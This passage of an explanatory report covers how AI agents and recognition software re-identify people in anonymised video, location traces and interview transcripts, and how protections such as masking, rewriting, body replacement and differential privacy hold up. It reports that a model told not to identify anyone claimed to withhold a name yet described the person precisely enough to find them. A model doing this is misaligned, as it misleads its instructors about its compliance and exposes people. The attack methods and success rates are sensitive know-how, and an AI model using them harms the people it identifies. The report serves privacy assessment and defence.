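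The threshold is lenient, since one set of humanitarian guidelines puts the acceptable risk at 5% or lower. However, Krčo and colleagues found that changing the threshold had little effect on the ranking of the tools.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, rebuilt the benchmark for Malaysia with local census data, local identifiers such as identity card and pension fund numbers, and texts in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia. The table shows the share of texts that still counted as re-identified. Presidio is a widely used Microsoft tool that finds and masks names, numbers and places. The last column shows results for a general language model given a published prompt for removing personal details.

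| Texts | How the details appear | Not anonymised | Presidio | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | plainly | 100% | 41% | 26% |
| US English | in unusual forms | 98% | 77% | 58% |
| US English | only implied | 32% | 30% | 19% |
| Malaysian English | plainly | 100% | 40% | 21% |
| Malaysian English | in unusual forms | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| Malaysian English | only implied | 35% | 2% | 7% |
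| Bahasa Malaysia | plainly | 100% | 52% | 20% |
| Bahasa Malaysia | in unusual forms | 96% | 28% | 37% |

The two studies used different language models to anonymise and to attack, so results can be compared safely only within each study. Presidio's 28% in the last row looks good, but in Bahasa Malaysia the tool also deleted most of the harmless words, so its texts' overlap with the originals averaged 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any risk score should be reported with a measure of how much of the data is left.

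RAT-Bench percentages do not measure the share of ordinary people at risk. Every record in the benchmark scored above 0.9 before anonymisation, so it tests only people who were already easy to identify. It also assumes that the attacker has a register of the whole population with everyone's birth date, occupation and marital status, which few attackers have. But the scoring can also understate risk, because it covers only the listed identifiers. The choir and the beehives from the hospital worker's interview would add nothing to her score, although they led to her name.

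Results for implied details depend heavily on how strong the benchmark's writers make the clues. In Chew and colleagues' tests, an attacker at first identified only 5% of the Malaysian English texts with implied details, even without anonymisation. They rewrote 61 of the 100 texts by hand to strengthen the clues, and the figure rose to 35%. In Bahasa Malaysia it stayed at 7%, and they left those texts out of the main comparison. A low score on implied details may mean that the text is safe, the clues were too faint or the attacking model was too weak.

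Anonymisation software can also overfit to a benchmark. Krčo and colleagues tested a method that rewrites a text repeatedly until a simulated attacker fails. When the method had the exact list of identifiers that the benchmark would score, only 2% of the plainly written texts remained identifiable, compared with 44% when it had five chosen at random from the list. An assessor therefore learns very little about a release if they tell the anonymiser what the test will look for.

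### AgentDoxx: risk as a name

AgentDoxx, by Wen and Li, tests whether an agent can find a person's name rather than infer their attributes. Wen and Li began with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to a public page. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an interview for each person about using AI at work, with eight questions modelled on the Anthropic interviews. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Although the interviews are invented, they are based on real people, so an agent can find those people on the web and the tester knows the right answer.

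With web search, the five best set-ups correctly named 47.0% to 48.3% of the 822 people. Without it, three open models named 15% to 28%, and the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. An answer counts as correct if any of the names offered is right, which is more generous than rank-1 accuracy.

Models use search either to confirm a name they already suspect or to find one. When Wen and Li reran two of the models without search, the models still got about 80% right in cases where they had already suspected the person, but only 25% and 18% where the name had first turned up in the search results. Once a page about the right person appeared in the results, the models named that person in 91% of cases, but even the best set-up found such a page for only 53% of the interviews. So the main limit was whether a search turned the person up, and the risk again depends on the share of people who can be found.

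Masking names helped little. Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, and at least one attacker still named the right person in 85.3% of them. The open model Kimi K3 scored exactly 85.3% by itself, so either no other model identified anyone Kimi missed or the combined figure is higher than reported. The percentage is a share of interviews already known to be identifiable, not of all interviews.

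When the researchers also told the models not to identify anybody, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But one model wrote that it was withholding the identity and then described a research post at two named institutions in enough detail to find its holder. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the right name had already appeared in the model's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, so a tester who scored only its final answers would report zero risk, yet it had retrieved pages naming the person for 62% of the interviews. The score should include the search log, because anyone who operates the agent can read it.

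Wen and Li's repeated checks left 43 names from the 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, a rate of 3.4%. The best result on the synthetic interviews was 48%, about fourteen times as high. The gap comes partly from a weaker model and a stricter count, but probably mostly from the choice of people. All 822 people in the synthetic set had a public page, and more than half are journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. If an attacker could name 48% of findable people, a rate of 3.4% would mean that about 7% of people were findable. This is only an illustration, since the real share is unknown.

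The count on the real interviews also changes with the definition of success. Li and Li applied an earlier attack to the same 1,250 interviews and kept 53, or 4.2%, because they accepted a match to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, as well as to a single person. Their benchmark of those 53 interviews is good for testing whether a protection works on people known to be at risk, but it can't show how many people are at risk because it leaves out everyone else.

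### Getting known answers without exposing people

Researchers can score a re-identification attack only if they know people's true identities, which they seldom do when the data has been anonymised. Lermen and colleagues did not know the identities of the 33 scientists, so they could only judge whether each match looked plausible. They rejected two of the 11 names their agent returned because the transcripts contradicted those matches.

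The most direct solution is to ask people for consent. The tester can then confirm every name, include people with no match, and use the same cameras or survey questions that produced the release. However, the groups are small, and people who mind being found are less likely to sign up. Accounts whose owners have published their names, such as those of the Hacker News users, provide more cases but have the same bias. Testing on either group probably overstates how well an attack would work against careful people.

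Researchers can test re-identification without knowing anyone's name by splitting one person's records in two and trying to match the halves. Lermen and colleagues did this with Reddit accounts, dropping every comment within six months of the split so that the halves would not mention the same events. Two halves of one account are still easier to match than two accounts that somebody keeps apart. The equivalent test for video and location data is to match two visits or two weeks of the same person, where the halves may share a coat, a phone or a season. This kind of test shows whether records can be linked, but does not show whether anybody can name the person.

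Synthetic records expose nobody's actual words, and a tester can make as many as needed and choose what share of the people in them can be found. Their weakness is that the benchmark's writers decide how many clues to include. In AgentDoxx, about 52% of the facts that Wen and Li had collected about each person appeared in the interview. Human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones (they were right 49.3% of the time), which shows that the interviews sound natural but not that they contain a natural amount of identifying detail. Records of wholly invented people, such as Ko and colleagues' small tables, have a further limit, because an agent cannot find anything about those people on the web.

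For a decision about one release, tests on consenting people give the best evidence, because the test can copy the release. Split records are better for measuring how accuracy changes with pool size. Synthetic records suit comparisons between models or over time, because researchers can repeat the same test without asking anyone's permission.

### Averages and the worst case

Suppose an attack on the staff survey identifies 1% of 2,000 employees, or 20 people, and 10 of them are among the 20 union officers who write a newsletter. The risk is then 50% for a union officer and about 0.5% for everybody else, so the 1% average is not accurate for either group.

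Published results also show that risk differs between groups of people. When Wen and Li counted only confident answers, recall averaged 51% for professors and 6% for actors. Professors have searchable publications and a listed employer, while an actor shares each film with a large cast. Averages over attackers are misleading too. The best single set-up named 48.3% of the people in AgentDoxx, but at least one set-up named the right person in 506 of the 822 interviews, or 62%. Any attacker can try to re-identify people in a published dataset, so 62% is closer to the real exposure, though an attacker who runs all the models also gets all their wrong names.

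Rocher and colleagues warn against treating a low average accuracy as a low risk, because even 5% accuracy means some people are identifiable. A large population doesn't solve this, because when a few combinations of details are common and very many are rare, the number of people with a unique combination grows with the population, even though their share falls. A high average is enough to show that a risk exists.

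One problem with reporting only the worst case is that almost every detailed release includes somebody who is easy to find. If one identifiable person is enough to fail, careless and careful releases get the same result, and organisations have less reason to improve. The worst case in a small test is also unstable, because the most exposed person in the release is probably not among the volunteers.

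The best compromise is to report the risk for the worst-off group instead of the worst-off person. Before the test, the assessor defines groups by what makes people easy to find, such as a public profile, a rare job or a long commute. The assessor then recruits enough volunteers in each group and reports the result of the strongest attack on it. The report can also include the average, for comparing one protection with another. Because the chain promises anonymity to each customer, the figure for the worst-off group should decide whether it may call the data anonymous.

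### A specification for video, location and text

No published benchmark covers all three kinds of data. The specification below fits the supermarket chain, and another organisation could replace the numbers with its own.

| | Video | Location | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | four weeks of blurred footage | a month of coded app traces | staff survey and customer transcripts |
| Pool sizes | 100, 1,000 (one day) and 28,000 visits (four weeks) | 100, 1,000 and all app users | 40 (one store), 200 and 2,000 staff; the open web for transcripts |
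| Who is findable | customers with an outside clip or a card payment | customers with a known home and workplace, or a few known points | staff with signed emails; customers with a public profile |
| Low budget | off-the-shelf gait and clothing models | fixed rules and an ordinary classifier | one language model without web search |
| High budget | the same models, trained further on the shop's footage | newer trained models and an agent that looks up addresses | several agents with web search and repeated runs |
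| Outside data | phone video from another day, till log, colleagues' descriptions | receipts, tagged posts, home and work addresses | emails on other subjects, staff pages, newsletters |

The pool sizes in each column show how fast accuracy falls as the pool grows. The largest should be the full real pool if the search can start from a volunteer, and at least a tenth of the real pool if the assessor has to use the scaling law. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that the risk in location data falls only slowly as the dataset grows, so a release that fails on 1,000 users will probably also fail on all app users.

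The report should give the chain's own estimate of the findable share, and the precision if that share were 100%, 10%, 1% and 0.01%. Calculating precision requires a false alarm rate. The assessor removed the matches for a third of the volunteers, but that is too few people to measure a small rate. The assessor can add people from a public research dataset, who almost certainly never shopped at the chain. Because their footage comes from other cameras, the software may reject them more easily than it would reject a real stranger, so the resulting false alarm rate is a lower limit.

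The budget should be set before the test as an amount of money and a number of hours per record. A limit on searches is a poor budget. Wen and Li capped their agents at ten searches per interview, while Li and Li set no cap. Among Wen and Li's set-ups, one model reached 38.9% in 13 seconds per interview, while another needed 127 seconds to reach 38.7%. However, giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason raised its result from 24.8% to 38.7%. Testing with both a low and a high budget shows what a curious neighbour could do and what a company with a reason to try could do.

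The assessor should list the outside data and record when it was collected, because a web search next month will return different pages. The test must also block any page that directly reveals the answer. Wen and Li removed every search result from the Reddit forum where they had found their 822 people. In a test of a real release, the assessor would block any page that the chain has published about its volunteers.

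Testers should test each release alone and then together with the others, as in the joint attack on the app and the footage. A name counts if it appears anywhere in the agent's answer or search log. The results should give the number of right and wrong names for each group of people, with an uncertainty range.

Every test result needs an expiry date. On the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. The models are of different classes, so not all of the difference is progress, but a risk estimate based on the first would have been badly wrong 15 months later. Six months is a reasonable limit, with an earlier retest if a much stronger model appears or somebody publishes data about the same people. If a dataset fails the retest, the chain can still withdraw it if only the consultancy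 has it. Once a dataset is on a public website, the chain may be unable to remove every copy, so it should publish only if the risk would still be acceptable after a large rise in the attacker's accuracy.

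## Choosing protections and testing them again

The chain learns from the tests which clues identify people. It can remove those clues, but the consultancy may need some of them. Each protection therefore needs two scores, one for how many people an attacker still identifies and one for how useful the data remains.

### Deleting names and masking other identifiers

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested 15 programs that find names in text, using German hospital letters, English court judgments, emails, and a mixed collection in English, Chinese and Arabic. They recommend replacing every word that any of 13 programs flags. On 400 hospital letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. In the mixed collection, it caught 99.1% of the words in people's names in English, 93.2% in Chinese and 87.8% in Arabic, so a chain whose staff write in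 several languages should test it in each language. The method also replaced 13% of the harmless words in the letters and 38% of those in the emails.

Deleting names leaves every other fact about a person in place. In the court judgments, the person who brought the case usually appears by name once, and then a median of 17 more times by role.

Masking also covers places, employers and dates. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li tested masking on the 53 Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had matched to people. After Microsoft's tool Presidio had masked the interviews, agents with web search still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 people, depending on the model. Wen and Li found a similar result with Presidio on synthetic interviews. Masking tools also work less well on unusual spellings and formats. In tests by Chew and colleagues, OpenAI's Privacy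 Filter left 18% of 100 Malaysian English texts identifiable when the details appeared plainly, and 59% when they appeared in unusual forms.

### The favourable evidence from hospital letters

In an October blog post with the same title as the preprint, Maier (2026) writes that pseudonymising clinical free text "has become very safe" with enough detectors.

The strongest measurements behind this come from the emails, which belonged to the collapsed US energy company Enron. The attacking software learned which words tend to surround each person's name, then used them to guess whom a replaced name stood for. On the original emails, it ranked the right person first among 3,697 people in 72.0% of searches. After the 13 programs had processed the emails, the figure was 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker first trained on labelled examples of other people. Another attack, which compared how often each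 false name appeared with how common real names are, identified nobody.

When the researchers replaced a word only if two programs agreed on it, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and linking became five times as successful. Maier concludes that organisations should spend money on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements.

That is good advice for names, but the evidence doesn't justify "very safe". The linking attack found the right patient in only 2.7% of searches even on the unprotected letters, so its failure on the protected ones is weak evidence that the protection works. The researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already stripped of real ones, and they left every date in place. No attacker searched the web. Discharge letters are probably harder to match through a web search than interviews about people's careers,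 because patients seldom publish details of their treatment, but nobody measured this.

The Medizininformatik-Initiative, a German programme for sharing medical data, reports that a language model did no better than guessing on texts that the programme's own replacement tool had processed. The texts were synthetic, so there was no real patient for a web search to find.

### Rewriting text against a simulated attacker

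A language model can play the attacker, report what gives the speaker away and rewrite the text until the attack fails. Li, Wen and Li built a program called AURA that does this in four steps:

1. A model with web search lists the details that could identify the speaker. It starts with eight standard ones, such as age, job and place of birth, and adds any that are peculiar to this person.
2. A model repeatedly infers those details from the transcript and rewrites it, until it can infer nothing more or reaches a limit. Comparing the result with the original shows which passages are risky.
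3. A model writes several alternative replacements for the risky passages only.
4. One model scores how much each version still leaks, and another scores how much research value it has lost. AURA discards versions that are still too specific and picks the one that leaks least.

For the hospital worker from the customer interviews, the eight standard details would cover her job and town, but the choir and the beehives would appear only among the added details.

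To measure usefulness, Li, Wen and Li listed 340 facts about the interviewees and 732 about what they said, and paired them into 4,758 combinations. A separate model checked how many combinations a reader could still recover. The table shows how many of the 53 people were identified by three attacking models.

| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
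| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated rewriting, eight details | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight details | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, eight details and added ones | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

More people remained identifiable with the detailed instructions than with the short ones, probably because the detailed ones also told the model what to preserve. The longer list of details made the biggest difference to AURA's privacy. With it, 97.5% of the facts about what people had said survived, and most of the lost facts were about who they were. The version in the last row runs on an open model, so the chain would not have to send its transcripts to an outside company.

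The sample is small, so finding 7 people out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 25%. The three attackers together found at least 7 people and possibly as many as 11. But everyone in the test was already known to be identifiable. If the chain's customers resemble the 1,250 interviewees, about 0.6% to 0.9% of them would remain at risk from these attacks.

### Replacing facts with false ones

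Replacing a name with a false one can protect a person better than replacing it with a neutral label. Maier and colleagues gave a language model one mention of a person in a court judgment and had it choose among ten names. It chose correctly 99.5% of the time on the original text, 34.0% when a neutral label replaced the name, and 11.0% when a false name did. They think the model had memorised judgments from its training data and that the false name misled it.

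An attacker who knows that the names are false can change them back to neutral labels. For the judgments, this produces exactly the same text as the version with neutral labels, so the 34.0% result applies again. The extra protection therefore depends on attackers not knowing how the chain prepared the text.

False facts also do damage. If the chain lists the laboratory worker as a pharmacist, a search for her will probably fail, but any comparison of shopping habits by job will be wrong. The altered description might also fit a real pharmacist who sings in a choir. The chain should therefore falsify only details that nobody will analyse, and say in the release that it has done so.

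### Blurring faces

Face blurring takes little computing power and barely affects most uses of a video. In *ReGenHuman*, Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about 1,000 clips. The model was right 86.4% of the time on the originals and 86.9% with faces blurred.

They also tested cross-camera matching on blurred clips from CCVID, whose test set has 151 people. The software ranked the right person first every time when people wore the same outfit and 86.6% of the time when they had changed clothes. Body-matching software can evidently match people well on these clips without using their faces.

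Blurring faces also removes some information that body-recognition models use. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that hiding the face lowered the accuracy of every body-recognition model tested, on most measures. For the supermarket, blurring is reasonable protection against someone who runs face recognition on the footage or knows a shopper's face, but poor protection against software that matches bodies.

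### Replacing bodies and altering gait

A video generator can replace each person in a clip with an invented one who does the same thing in the same place. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called MOSAIC. It cuts each person out of the clip and gives the generator a description of somebody with a different age, build, skin tone and outfit. The generator then fills the gap, using the gap's outline to place the new body.

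They tested it on 50 clips of people filmed by others. The attacker took pictures of the original person from the first 40% of a clip and searched for that person in the last 40% of each protected clip. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

| Protection | Matching by appearance | Matching trained to ignore clothes | Face recognition | Gait recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
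| New face only | 97.5% | 95.2% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole body blurred | 78.7% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole body painted grey | 6.1% | 8.9% | 4.1% | 21.3% |
| New body (ReGenHuman) | 63.8% | 80.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% |
| New body (MOSAIC) | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |

Painting people grey protects them best, but ordinary detection software then found only 8.1% of them, compared with 89.5% after MOSAIC. MOSAIC's 24.5% comes from so few clips that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 38%.

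Gait recognition still works after a person's body is replaced in a video because the new body moves as the old one did. In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) found that their own replacement method only halved the accuracy of gait matching. They warn that the usual cross-camera tests miss gait because those tests depend mostly on clothing and texture. An action-recognition model trained on their altered videos was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for one trained on the originals.

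*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that alters a sequence of silhouettes so that a person's gait looks less like their own and more like someone else's. On the test part of a laboratory dataset of 124 people, it reduced average rank-1 accuracy from 87.2% to 20.0%. A simpler method that distorts the outline reduced it to 5.0% but left the data less useful for medical screening. Software that screens walks for curvature of the spine was right 91.4% of the time on the original silhouettes, 74.2% after GaitProtector and 59.3% after the simpler method.

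Imitating a real person's walk is risky for that person. In 47.5% of the tests, the recognition software matched the walk to the person GaitProtector had imitated. Duan and colleagues recommend imitating volunteers or synthetic walks.

Replacing people in video is also slow. Sun and colleagues' method takes about two minutes on one graphics chip for a five-second clip. At that speed, four weeks of footage from one camera that runs 12 hours a day would take about 11 months to process.

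### Coarser locations

Suppose 20,000 people use the chain's app, and the chain publishes only each person's home and work district. With 30 districts there are 900 pairs, so each pair has about 22 people on average. Some pairs will have only one or two, and the chain would have to drop those, as under k-anonymity. The consultancy would still learn which districts shoppers commute between, though not which bus stop or street they use.

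This works because each record holds only two places. If the chain instead published a month of each person's movements by district, the order and timing of the visits would single people out again. Using larger areas reduces uniqueness only slowly, so the chain protects people better by shortening the traces.

### Publishing only totals

Totals and averages contain no individual records, so there is no walk, comment or trace to match. Comparing two of them can still reveal one person's answer.

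For example, a store asks its staff to rate their manager from 1 to 5 and publishes the average. In May, 40 people answer and the average is 3.50, so the ratings add up to 140. In June one person joins, nobody else changes their rating, and the average is 3.44. Forty-one ratings with that average add up to 141, so the new employee gave the manager a 1.

The chain can refuse to publish totals for small groups, but if two large groups differ by one person, subtracting one total from the other reveals that person's figure. The chain cannot know in advance which figures someone will compare, or what they already know.

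### Differential privacy

Differential privacy solves this by adding random noise to the results. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without her data)

The same holds with the two datasets swapped. If ε (epsilon) is small, whatever the chain publishes would have been almost as likely if she had not taken part. The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is and whatever else they know, so better AI does not weaken it.

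Suppose 17 of the 40 people in one store say they have looked for another job. One person's answer changes this count by at most 1. The chain adds random noise x, drawn from the Laplace distribution with density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). With ε = 1, x is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. If x is 1, the chain publishes 18.

The manager knows the other 39 answers, 16 of which were yes, and thinks the last employee was equally likely to have said yes or no. If she said yes, the true count is 17 and the noise was 1. If she said no, the count is 16 and the noise was 2. Noise of 1 is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as noise of 2, so the manager's estimate that she said yes rises from 50% to 73%, the highest that any published number could raise it.

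| ε | Highest the manager's estimate can rise, from 50% | Size of the noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | up to 30 |
| 1 | 73% | up to 3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | up to 0.6 |
| 10 | 99.995% | up to 0.3 |

Each release weakens the protection. If the chain published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, anybody could average the noise away, so the values of ε for separate releases add up. To publish ten yes-or-no questions with a total ε of 1, the chain can use an ε of 0.1 for each. Noise of up to 30 would ruin a count of 40 people in one store, but it would shift a percentage of all 2,000 employees by only 1.5 points at most. A table of how many shoppers visit each aisle needs more noise, because a shopper who visits 20 aisles changes 20 counts.

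A good privacy guarantee can still let others draw conclusions about a person from data about their group. If the survey shows that nearly all night staff want to leave, the manager will suspect that a night worker who never answered wants to leave too.

An organisation can also use the term "differential privacy" for a very weak guarantee. Chew and colleagues generated 400,000 artificial population records from Malaysian census data with ε = 5, a setting that in the worst case would let the manager in the example become 99.3% sure. They did not publish the records, because the terms of use for the original data prohibited it.

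The label "differentially private" is least informative for text, because the guarantee usually covers one word at a time. Li, Wen and Li tested a method that replaces words at random, favouring ones that fit the context, with ε = 10 per word. No attacker identified any of the 53 people, but no reader could recover any of the 4,758 combinations either. An ε of 10 allows an attacker's odds about each original word to shift by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the formal guarantee gives the speaker almost no protection. The method prevented identification by destroying the content of the text. With ε = 140, attackers identified 4 to 10 people and 59.3% of the combinations survived, which is worse than AURA's best version on nearly every measure.

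### Keeping the data and answering questions

The chain can also keep the footage and transcripts on its own computers. Approved researchers send in a question or a program, and an employee checks the result before releasing it. Outsiders then have no copies to attack later with better software. If somebody finds a new attack, the chain can tighten the rules the same day.

People with access can still misuse it or recognise a neighbour, and a researcher who asks enough questions can compare totals as in the rating example. The chain can limit these risks by logging every question and adding differentially private noise to the answers, up to a fixed total ε. This takes staff time and slows research, and the chain must stop answering questions once that total is used up.

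The choice is fairly clear for the chain's own releases. The consultancy wants to know how people move through the aisles, which noisy totals can show without any video leaving the shop. Noisy totals also suit the staff survey. Researchers need the interview transcripts in full sentences, so the chain should rewrite them using a list of details drawn up for each speaker. A few people remained identifiable even after this, so the chain should share the transcripts only with approved researchers.

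### Anonymity that customers arrange for themselves

AI agents may also help people stay anonymous. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that an agent can browse, pay and receive goods without revealing its user's identity. It might use its own account, a single-use payment card and a parcel locker. The shop could then not profile customers or adjust prices to their postcode or presumed race. They add that the same anonymity would destroy the evidence people need to prove discrimination, and that the people who most need such agents are the least able to afford them.

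For online orders, this is a stronger protection than most of those above, because a shop cannot leak information it never had. Mukherjee and Chang concede that device fingerprints, payment records, a delivery address or links between sessions could defeat it. Shopping habits could provide such links, as film ratings did for Netflix subscribers. An agent that orders the same dog food, oat milk and gluten-free flour every Thursday leaves a recognisable pattern even if it changes accounts each time. The agent's provider may also know the user's name. This protection does not help the shopper in the red coat, because she walks past the cameras herself.

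### Attackers that the protection was not built for

The most common mistake in testing a protection is trying it only against the attack it was designed to stop. The new faces in Chen and colleagues' table cut face recognition from 98.4% to 22.4% but left body matching unchanged, so a vendor who tested only face recognition would have reported a success.

ReGenHuman shows that the same can happen with whole bodies. Sun and colleagues searched for their altered clips among the original CCVID recordings and found the right person 3.2% of the time when the clothes were the same and 1.4% when they had changed, both close to guessing. They call the method anonymous by construction because no pixel of the original person can reach the output. Chen and colleagues, using a matcher from the same family as Sun's, matched 80.8% of ReGenHuman's clips to the right person.

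The two tests are not directly comparable, and Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor's method against their own. But their set-up takes both pictures from one recording, which is closer to tracking a shopper through a single visit. One likely cause is that ReGenHuman's generator works from a detailed written description of the original clip. That description may mention the clothes, and a guarantee about pixels does not cover it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a woman kept her dress. On their museum footage, describing the real person to MOSAIC's generator raised the success rate of the matcher that ignores clothes from 16.4% to 24.4%.

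AURA has a similar gap because it changes only the risky passages and leaves the rest of a transcript in the speaker's own wording. Li, Wen and Li tested it against agents that search for facts, so their results do not show whether a manager with years of the speaker's emails could recognise the style.

An attacker can also adapt by running the protection software on clips of people they know and training a matcher on whatever identifying traits survive. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) therefore recommends retraining the recognition software on protected data, using several recognition systems and choosing test cases that are hard to protect. Chen and colleagues used ready-made matchers and left adaptive attackers to future work, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher figures than those reported for MOSAIC.

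The chain can reuse its volunteers for the second round. The assessor protects their footage, traces and texts exactly as the chain would protect the release, then repeats every attack from the earlier tests, including those the protection was not designed to stop. At least one attacker should know how the protection works and train on protected data from other volunteers.

The assessor should report each score on the protected data beside the score on the original data, as in the gait test. If an attack already fails on the original data, as it did on the German letters, its failure on the protected data is not evidence of safety. Before the test, the consultancy should also list the questions it wants to answer with the data, so that the assessor can check whether the protected data can still be used to answer them.

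## Deciding whether the law treats the data as anonymous

The second round of tests measures how many volunteers an attacker can still identify in the chain's protected footage, traces and texts. Whether the GDPR applies to those releases is a legal question that depends partly on these scores and partly on who holds the data and what else they can obtain.

### The European test

Under European law, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if no one could identify the person it relates to by means "reasonably likely to be used".

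Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Video of a shopper relates to the shopper through its content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic through its purpose if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic. Taxi positions relate to the drivers through their effect, because a company that collects them only to plan routes can also see when each driver takes a break. Blurred footage clearly relates to the shoppers in it, so whether it is anonymous depends on whether anyone can identify them.

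The likelihood of identification does not have to be zero, only insignificant in practice. The EU's Court of Justice accepts three reasons for disregarding a method: it is impossible, it takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or the law forbids it. The board reads these reasons narrowly:

- If a company cannot run an attack but could easily hire someone who can, the attack counts.
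- The chain may assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not, such as earlier break-ins at similar companies.
- A contract is not a legal prohibition. It can support technical measures, but the parties may change or ignore it.
- The chain should not rely on nobody wanting to identify its customers, because motives are hard to prove and people also identify others by accident.

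The consultancy's signed promise not to identify shoppers therefore only slightly strengthens the chain's case that the data is anonymous. That case is weaker if the holder of the data can legally use outside data to identify people. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a visitor's changing internet address could be personal data for a website's operator, because the operator had legal means to get the visitor identified from the internet provider's records.

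### EDPS v SRB

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB collected comments from former shareholders and creditors on whether it owed them compensation. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could trace back. It gave the comments to its contractor, the consulting firm Deloitte, without listing Deloitte as a recipient.

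The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the commenters. The SRB sued, and the EU's General Court largely agreed with it, holding that the EDPS had to judge identifiability from Deloitte's perspective, according to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025, according to its *Press Release No 107/25* (2025).

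The Court held that a comment relates to its author because it expresses the author's opinion. It also held that coded data is not personal data for everybody, so a holder with no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes may hold anonymous data. However, Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the Court tied the duty to inform people of who will receive their data to the position of the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) when it collects the data. The SRB knew the names at that time, so it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone from the codes.

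Because of this reasoning, the Court did not have to decide whether Deloitte could have identified anybody. The judgment establishes that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, but it gives no worked example of a holder for whom data was anonymous. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which closely follows the GDPR.

If the chain sends coded survey comments to an independent research institute, the comments may be anonymous for the institute. The chain must still tell its employees that the institute will receive them.

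### The draft guidelines

The board adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026, partly to take account of this judgment. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October, and no final version had appeared by early December, so details may change. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who issue fines wrote them.

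The draft lets an organisation choose between two approaches. Under the contextual approach, it lists everyone who might get the data and judges whether each of them could identify a person. It may overlook someone's means of doing so and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between holders and asks whether anyone could identify a person. The likely mistake with this approach is to treat anonymous data as personal.

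Both approaches apply the same legal standard. An organisation could start with the simplified test, because it can safely call data that passes anonymous without studying every possible holder. If the data fails, the organisation can go on to the contextual analysis, and an outsider cannot use the failure as proof that the data is personal.

Both approaches use the same three criteria.

| Criterion | The data passes if | How the supermarket's data could fail |
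|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of details belongs to only one person | only one shopper in the video has a red coat and a grey rucksack |
| No Linkage | nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | a card payment matches the time at which a shopper stands at the till |
| No Inference | nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | a location trace shows where a customer lives and works |

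Under the last criterion, a conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must rely on the data rather than on general knowledge. "Green is a popular colour" lets a reader guess that a man called Connor likes green, but the guess relies on general knowledge about the population, so the statement passes the criterion.

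The board suggests that the organisation check whether a release relates to a person by producing it twice, once with and once without that person's records. If a conclusion about the person is possible only from the version that includes their records, the release relates to them. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

Totals can also fail to be anonymous. In one of the board's examples, a manager sees only how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5. If everyone took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member of the team is critical.

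Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the organisation then has to check whether somebody could use the isolated or linked record to tell a person apart from others and treat them differently.

### One identifiable person is enough

Because the board counts an attack as successful even if it works against only one person, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Otherwise the organisation must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the risky records separately.

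This standard is hard for the customer interviews to meet. If the customers resemble the people in the Anthropic interviews, about 0.6% to 0.9% of them would remain identifiable after the best rewriting method in the previous section. Among 100 customers, the chance that at least one is identifiable would be 45% to 60%.

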